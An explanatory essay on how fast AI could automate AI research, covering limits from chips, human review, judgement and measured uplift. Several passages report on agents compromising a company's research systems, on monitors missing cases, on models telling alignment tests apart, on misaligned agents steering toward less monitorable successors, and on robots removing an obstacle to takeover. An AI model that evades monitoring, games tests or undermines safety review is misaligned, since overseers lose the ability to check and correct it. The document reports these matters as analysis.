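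Part of the limit comes from experiments that must run in sequence. If a project needs ten three-day experiments, each designed using the results of the one before, it will take a month no matter how many chips it has, though faster chips would shorten it. Training a frontier model, which can take three months or more, is the longest such wait and helps set the cycle length on which Burtsev's speed limit depends. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though it isn't clear how far that could go.

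To be useful, a million researchers must also be able to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI takes over research from people. But copies also tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

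After automation, the outcome depends on how quickly the capacity for parallel research grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as research effort, it never holds anything back, and the standard models are right.
- If it grows faster than the technology itself improves but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

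Past data can therefore rule out an explosion more easily than establish one. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, Trammell's model doesn't explode either. If algorithms have improved faster, whether the model explodes still depends on how much research can be done in parallel, which almost nobody has studied.

He proposes an experiment to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and see how much progress each group made in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work. Researchers could then test how much that size increases with better coordination tools. METR's agents stalled on a similar task, but a single run can't show whether they were interfering with each other or had used up the easy improvements.

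### If software stalls but chips keep coming

The limits described so far apply most strongly when the number of chips is fixed. But a company with a useful model can use its revenue to buy more chips, even if its algorithms have stopped improving. More chips allow more experiments and larger models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, existing algorithms also become more efficient at larger scale. AI already helps design chips, and might eventually help run the factories that make them.

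Davidson and colleagues model this as a network of industries in which research in one makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help researchers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition more simply, saying that each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. If $100 returned $110, spending all of that on AI again would return $121, whereas if $100 returned only $90, each round would be smaller than the last.

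The loop doesn't depend on AI research, because the AI could be making products or doing medical research instead. This helps explain how the simulation by Davidson and colleagues could reach infinite growth within six years with so little automation outside software. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent such growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will slow progress.

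Six years would also allow very few generations of chip factories, so the simulation is better evidence that the loops reinforce each other than of when they would do so.

### A slow-learning AI with fast-growing factories

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov describes what might happen if AI automated its own development but software hardly improved for years. In this scenario, AI systems learn to do this work by 2028–2032. They think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but they gain deep new skills only when the next model finishes training, which takes weeks or months. Most of that time is spent waiting for chips, so removing people from the process doesn't speed it up much.

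Nesov expects the growth of computing power to slow sharply after about 2032. Chipmakers depend on a limited supply of the machines that print the finest circuits, and by then companies will be retiring old chips almost as fast as they install new ones. In his scenario, robots end the slowdown:

- By 2030–2034, AI has made robots useful for almost any kind of work, and industry starts converting to build them.
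- By 2034–2039, factories run by robots and AI can support as much production of computing hardware as human industry can.
- If those factories double their capacity every year, they grow about 1,000-fold in ten years, which takes the scenario to 2044–2050.

Nesov argues that by then even slow-learning systems could do centuries of research in months and would find whatever breakthrough had been missing. He presents this as the longest the wait could be. He gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032, because someone could at any time discover a faster way for AI to learn.

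Several commenters thought *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* was too pessimistic. One doubted that growth in computing power would slow, since chipmakers have better designs on the way and strong reasons to expand. Another expected investors to pay for mass production of robots before the robots were profitable, as they had with data centres. If either commenter is right, Nesov's dates should be earlier.

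Other assumptions make the scenario look too fast. According to one commenter, the robot industry has grown about fivefold in the past 20 years, which is far slower than doubling every year. Nesov also assumes that 1,000 times as much computing power would make each training cycle 1,000 times as fast, cutting a three-month run to about two hours. If Trammell is right, much of the extra hardware would instead be used to run more experiments in parallel, because the steps within each experiment still have to happen in order.

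Even if the breakthrough never came, the robots in Nesov's scenario could end AI's dependence on human labour by the late 2030s, which would remove one obstacle to a takeover.

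## How human judgement and review limit the pace

As long as people choose the problems, check the code and approve the large training runs, AI researchers have to wait for people as well as for chips. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967, for computers that split a job among many processors. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

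speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s].

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks of that work ten times as fast. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but people still need two weeks for their part. The project now takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would take two weeks, only five times as fast as before.

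| Share of the work AI does | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, a company gains much more by giving it more of the work that people still do than by making it faster.

The share in the formula is a share of the time the work used to take. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but writing code was only part of the work, so that figure can't be used as the share in the table. The formula also assumes that people and AI take turns. A researcher who starts a second project while agents work on the first loses less time waiting, and might complete five times as many projects even with AI that is only ten times as fast. Five is still the limit, because each project needs two weeks of the researcher's own time.

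*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If so, a session would be only 1.25 times as fast if the AI worked instantly, but five times as fast if people replied instantly. But an idle session wastes little, and the person may be busy directing other sessions, so the figure doesn't show that instant replies would speed up Anthropic's research as a whole fivefold.

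### Which steps still need people

Pistillo and colleagues find that AI companies have automated most of the execution of research and much of the checking. Decisions are the least automated part, since people still set the overall direction and senior staff approve expensive training runs and releases. As Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste*, METR assessed agents inside four AI companies early that year and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or budgets.

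Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues take this as a sign that important decisions are passing from people to AI. But an agent can lead a project that it didn't choose. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, for example, the agents designed every test, but people had chosen the research question.

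Some human steps slow the work much more than others. A company approves major training runs only occasionally, and each decision takes little time compared with the months of training that follow. But it reviews code constantly, and the amount to review grows as the agents write more.

### Review as a bottleneck

Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. It also says it had far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it could pursue. When the company ran its automated Claude reviewer on old changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Those bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time, so this result is good evidence that AI can add to human review. It is much weaker evidence that AI could replace human review, because it doesn't show how many bugs people catch that Claude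 would miss.

Automatic tests don't replace a reviewer either. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether a model has fixed a real bug. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were just untidy, while others didn't fix the bug or broke another part of the program.

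Maintainers are inconsistent judges, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, without being told who had written each change. The estimate that they would reject half of the AI changes already accounts for this inconsistency.

The models had one attempt each and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to criticism, so METR doesn't conclude that they were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, so the rejection rate is probably lower now, though nobody has repeated the study with current models.

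Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed. At least 59% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A company that relied on tests like these would accept some bad code and reject some good code.

Outside programming, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams assisted by AI scored 91%, and teams led by AI scored about 37%. Anthropic points out that AI systems now do about as well as possible on a benchmark in which they rerun a paper's code and confirm the results. Rerunning code is a narrower task than looking for mistakes in it, which the teams without AI did best.

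AI can still save reviewers a lot of time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that throws out as many wrong solutions as it can while limiting how many correct ones it loses. It helped settle three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a large area of modern mathematics, and experts confirmed the results. Because experts still check the solutions it keeps, its mistakes may waste their time or lose a good idea, but they don't put a wrong answer into use.

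### An exercise with imaginary AI

In March 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, described an exercise about what would limit people's work if AI got much better at carrying out their instructions. Three of his colleagues spent two hours playing themselves over two simulated workdays, pretending to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours, roughly 17 times that of the best models at the time. Most participants estimated that they would have got three to five times as much done as with real AI, but Kwa warns against giving this estimate much weight.

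The agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the researchers had them. The researchers still had to understand the results, decide what to do next and keep track of the work. By the second day, one researcher was kept busy just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built.

Kwa then sketched a future METR project that would take 42 days, including about eight hours of work by agents. The rest would be human work, experiments and waiting, including ten days to get access to an unreleased model and 14 days for its developer to review the findings. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would be less than 1% shorter. An AI company that studied its own model could avoid some of these delays, so its projects might speed up much more. The exercise relied on what three people imagined they would do, so it is more useful for identifying possible delays than for measuring them.

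The participants also proposed ways to reduce the delays. One of them, Tom Cunningham, suggested that agents could predict what colleagues would say about a draft, so that researchers could fix the obvious problems before asking for feedback. Researchers could also start long experiments before they know whether they will need the results, although this would waste computing power when they guess wrong.

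### Whether larger projects need more human effort

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect people to continue to limit the pace. Liang treats a project as a long series of decisions. Some are new, meaning the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. If a fixed share of decisions is new, and each takes a person a fixed amount of effort, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but the total still grows with the project.

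Work can speed up greatly even when human judgement limits the pace. In one of Liang's simulations, human effort falls from 1.05 units per decision to 0.06 when agents can infer 99% of what people want. The same staff could then direct about 17 times as much work.

Liang also argues that small errors force people to keep checking. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep at least an 80% chance of no errors between checks, someone would have to check every 22 steps. If the agent were right 99.9% of the time, checking every 223 steps would be enough. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore cuts the checking about tenfold, so this limit looks less permanent than Liang suggests.

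As Liang acknowledges, the model largely assumes its main result. Human effort could grow more slowly than the project if one instruction settled many later decisions, if a computer could check the output, or if an agent learned what people wanted as it worked. Liang thinks the last of these is the most likely to prove the model wrong.

If Liang is right, people slow AI down much more in frontier research than in applying existing knowledge. That would put defence against misuse at a disadvantage, because an attacker using AI to apply known methods would be slowed less than a researcher looking for a new kind of protection.

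### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested whether Claude could make some of the small decisions that researchers make all day. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

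The judge preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the staff had made a poor decision, and even an ordinary suggestion has a good chance of beating a known mistake. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

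The two results give a rough break-even point. If researchers made poor choices at a fraction *x* of all such moments, the model would win 0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) of the time, which reaches half when *x* is about 68%. So researchers' judgement is still better overall unless they choose poorly about two-thirds of the time. The calculation leaves out moments that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the actual break-even point could be different.

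The second set of moments also helps to rule out a simple bias, since a judge that always picked Claude's suggestions would have picked them there too. But a judge that has seen the outcome may still be biased by hindsight, and rate a careless experiment above a sensible one because it succeeded by luck.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. There were only 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. A model like this could already be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher has the judgement to tell when to take its advice.

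### Is research judgement a lasting human advantage?

Researchers often call this kind of judgement "taste", meaning a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. It matters most when computing power is scarce. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post about measuring taste, describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. If AIs had poor taste, a million of them doing research could use up a company's computing time on experiments that weren't worth running.

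The best evidence for a human advantage comes from *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. The ideas in the AI proposals scored only 18% for similarity to the human papers, on a scale where 100% is how closely the human papers matched one another. The agents often found the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

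Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which, since an unpublished idea might still be good. The experts rated the AI proposals worst, relative to the papers, on likelihood of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, which counts against the idea that AI was finding good directions people had missed. But human researchers had a head start, since many papers from 2026 must have grown out of projects already under way. The models tested also include small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better.

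Kanke used stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments at a time, predicted their results and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. Another AI system then tried to run all of them, regardless of rank. AI judges rated 194 of 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

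The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice matched the judges' most valued experiment more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment they had written first. The study did not compare the models with human researchers, who might also find it hard to rank five experiments they had just thought of. Still, it suggests that current AI can propose many worthwhile experiments but is not much help in deciding which to run.

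Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) offers some support. It describes small models trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The trained models outperformed much larger frontier models, and some of the skill carried over to fields outside the training data. So ordinary training can improve at least one part of taste when there are past results to learn from.

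It is easier to train AI to predict a benchmark score than to decide whether the benchmark is worth improving. The value of a research direction may not be clear for years, and few people try the alternatives, so AI has much less to learn from. AI will therefore probably match people at choosing the next experiment well before it matches them at choosing a research programme. Nothing in these studies suggests that people will always be better at choosing research programmes.

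### People who slow the work and people who make it safe

A person can slow down research without making it safer, for example by delaying code for review and then approving it without understanding it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the person in the loop may see too little, get involved too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame for a failure they had no real control over.

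Someone who can stop a training run may rarely do so and may delay the company little, but still make a great difference when something goes wrong. OpenAI's staff slowed the work when they paused part of the company's training for two weeks in July, after agents compromised its research systems. Amdahl's law can show how much such a pause slows the work, but not how valuable the pause is.

People now see very little of what agents do inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in every million of all records, or fewer. Reading so few can't slow the agents' work much, but it could still provide some protection if the monitors reliably picked out the worst cases.

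AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of frontier models before release, that many of the properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Companies typically use one AI agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the monitor misses more, human reviewers will see fewer of the cases that matter, even if they spend as much time on review.

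The people who approve a new model have a similar problem, because they rely on behavioural tests. A November entry in METR's *Notes* reports that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because something in the test looks fake. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Even full authority to refuse a release offers little protection if a dangerous model gets the same test results as a safe one.

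Pistillo and colleagues worry most about what happens when companies hand decisions to AI agents as well. A misaligned agent with that authority could steer research towards models that are harder to monitor, or approve a successor without enough safeguards. They stress that agents of roughly today's ability could pose this danger if nobody effectively checked their decisions, even without an intelligence explosion or AI that builds its successors without people. Their report is partly an argument for new disclosure rules, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

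Amdahl's law also helps to explain why a company might remove the people who make the work safe. Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days, including two for a careful safety review. If everything else becomes ten times as fast but the review still takes two days, its share of the total time rises from 2% to 17%. If everything else becomes 100 times as fast, its share is 67%, and a company that dropped the review could develop models three times as quickly as a rival that kept it.

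## How much AI speeds up AI research

By mid-2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Yet in April, Anthropic had judged that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its overall progress. These claims could all be true, because the amount of code merged, individual productivity and overall progress are different measures.

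There are two main ways to measure what AI contributes. One is to compare how much people produce with and without AI; the ratio of the two is called uplift. The other is to give an AI system a research task to do on its own and compare the result with what people can do.

### Trials with and without AI

The most reliable way to measure uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR (2026) has run two such trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

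The slowdown finding is out of date because it describes the AI tools of early 2025. The developers' mistake still matters because many later figures rely on people's own estimates, and these developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up.

The second trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so AI could have slowed either group slightly.

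METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks, and one avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

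A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of those hours, and could do the other 20 hours of work ten times as fast. If the developer keeps those 20 hours of work out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%, although AI could cut the total from 100 hours to 78.

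*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-examines the data with this problem in mind. The overall speedup is about 6%, or about 20% on assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Both figures are far below the speedups people reported a few months later, although those were different people and often had better models.

Better trials are possible but expensive. METR could pay more for shorter experiments, or assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks from the trial, but even more might refuse to take part. METR has also studied 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code to see whether such records could at least set an upper limit on the speedup from AI.

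### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are cheaper and can include people who would refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked about speed and value separately. If AI takes an hour to build an interactive chart that would have taken a week by hand, the gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value is small if nobody much needed the chart.

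The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The range comes from three versions of the question about value. In one, respondents estimated how many months the same valuable work would have taken without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR had expected some of the versions to produce closer answers, which suggests that people find it hard to estimate how much value AI adds.

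Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial measured a slowdown in the same period as the 2025 estimate. The respondents and the trial participants did different work, so both results could be right, but people may also still overestimate how much the older tools helped.

There are other reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

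In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. This estimate covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out extra work such as unneeded charts. But it was still an estimate of output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

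The difference between twofold and fourfold may be partly real. Anthropic's researchers had a model that the public couldn't use, and they work at a company organised around AI agents. They also have more reason than most people to think highly of Claude. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, since managers may be less biased than the employees.

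### What eight times as much code implies

Figures from company records don't depend on people's memory, but they are harder to interpret. Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. OpenAI's president says that AI writes 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. These shares don't measure how much more the companies get done. If AI wrote every line at the speed of a human programmer, the share would be 100% and programmers would have more free time, but the code would arrive no sooner.

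The amount of code is more informative. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the second quarter. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the code also does work that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic probably would not have spent that much of someone's time on it.

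In a note that some of his METR colleagues disagree with, Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. He then used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

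With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. The answer hardly changed when Kwa assumed that it can do so more easily or less easily. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Whitfill and Wu used for chips and staff.

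| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In each row, researchers produce eight times as much code. If extra code is of little use without more planning, they shift time from coding to planning, so they must code extremely fast to produce that much. If code easily replaces planning, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, which Kwa describes as a mathematical coincidence that works best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

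If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could have at most doubled, even if AI wrote code instantly. So either human work limits output less than Amdahl's law suggests, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old code.

The second explanation may be partly right. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI (central estimate 1.83 times as many). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, its useful output is only about 4.4 times its old level. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 when he also accounts for AI speeding up easy code more than difficult code. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times its old level.

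Researchers may also use AI to write code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. If that is correct, the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which used the fourfold estimate, overstates the strength of the current feedback.

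### From one researcher to the whole company

A company's research also depends on chips, so an uplift of 2.5 for every researcher would make its research less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which the speedup from better labour is the uplift raised to the power 0.55. By this formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

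This may explain why Anthropic, in its April report on Mythos Preview, described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress, with the gains mostly in engineering and not in research judgement. But under Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic's own evidence conflicts with that description, because a fourfold uplift would make research about 2.1 times as fast. Either the researchers overestimated their gains or labour matters less than the formula assumes. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its judgement, so outsiders can't tell which.

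The companies reached similar conclusions about later models. In July Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no GPT-5.6 model reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Kwa finds this less reassuring than it sounds. If a company waits until AI has doubled its overall pace, AI may already be doing more than 90% of its coding. The supply of chips is also growing, so progress could become much faster before AI alone doubles the pace.

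### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and the increase may mean that a negligible use of chips has become a noticeable one. The number of tokens OpenAI's agents used internally rose about 22-fold in the same period. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. For example, both figures would rise if a researcher left ten agents working on a bad idea.

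OpenAI's September figures better reflect how people work. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

For comparison, a researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 a day. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its prices, but it could use the same chips for experiments or sell their output. It uses the chips to run coding agents instead, which suggests that it thinks the agents are worth a lot, though it could be wrong.

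OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The company had many more chips by then, so it can't attribute the whole increase to AI. Comparing teams with similar amounts of computing but different access to agents would help separate the effect of AI from that of the extra chips, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

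### AI alone on tasks with a score

Testing AI on work it does alone avoids having to guess what a person would have done without it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude changes the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

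Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that the result is not a speedup of real training. The comparison between the two models is more useful because both started from the same code, and it shows very rapid improvement at this kind of task.

Agents showed a similar advantage on a more varied task, closing 97% of a performance gap while two people closed 23%. The budgets were fairly similar. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, and two people working for a week at $150 an hour would cost about $12,000, plus any computing they used. But the agents' lead may be smaller on the problem that the test represents, since their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

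Outside language models, *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 scientific benchmarks in 11 fields. The agents beat the best published result on every one. Claude Opus improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, almost entirely through standard engineering tricks, not new scientific ideas. When the researchers added simple aids, such as checklists and help with managing experiments, the average improvement rose to 20.1%. Such a large gain from the same model suggests that many tests understate what a model could do with better tools.

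### The expenditure horizon

A 52-fold or a 1% improvement is hard to judge without knowing what people could have achieved for the same money. METR therefore proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve equal improvements. The agent is the better choice only below that budget.

Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 of their time, while an agent finds a 1% speedup for $500 and nothing after that. The agent is far ahead at $500, but people catch up at $2,500 and then overtake it, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

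METR estimated how much human work it takes to make progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which its agents soon ran out of improvements. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements and had an AI model estimate the work behind the others. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

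METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend over five days, including the cost of running experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured them again. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. METR estimates that human work on the whole contest was worth about $250,000.

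The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached the target accuracy. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the chips, but described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs".

The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people cost:

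| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it may have underestimated the human effort, partly because it left out most of the time contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas. If so, the main estimate understates how well the agents did.

### Why agents win with small budgets and lose with large ones

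Ten runs of an agent won't necessarily beat a person on a budget of $10,000, even if one run beats a person on a budget of $1,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly and cheaply picks all the apples it can reach, while a person is slower but can climb. More agents of the same kind would reach for the same low branches, so after a while extra money adds almost nothing.

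In the speedrun, the agents mostly adjusted existing settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variations that were largely combinations of a few settings. People more often changed the design of the model or the system that trains it. Agents had also contributed to the version that METR started from, so some of the improvements they were able to find had already been made.

This also helps to explain why the improvement was 52-fold in one test and 1.5% in another. Early in the NanoGPT contest, when people could still borrow well-known techniques, each 1% improvement cost about $200. Later it cost more than ten times as much. Anthropic's test leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas METR started after dozens of people had already looked for improvements. AI companies do both kinds of work, so an agent might quickly clean up the code for a new experiment but find very little to improve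 in a training system that experts have worked on for years.

These results may change quickly as models improve. On OpenAI's NanoGPT test, GPT-5.5 scored 2.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.7%. But the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%, so a single test doesn't reliably rank models. OpenAI's scores also may not be comparable with METR's.

The expenditure horizon applies only to AI working alone. A person who used an agent for the easy improvements and then looked for harder ones might do better than either would alone. If agents stopped falling behind people at larger budgets, the two curves would never cross and the measure would no longer work. METR notes that if this happened across all of AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

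### AI alone on open-ended research

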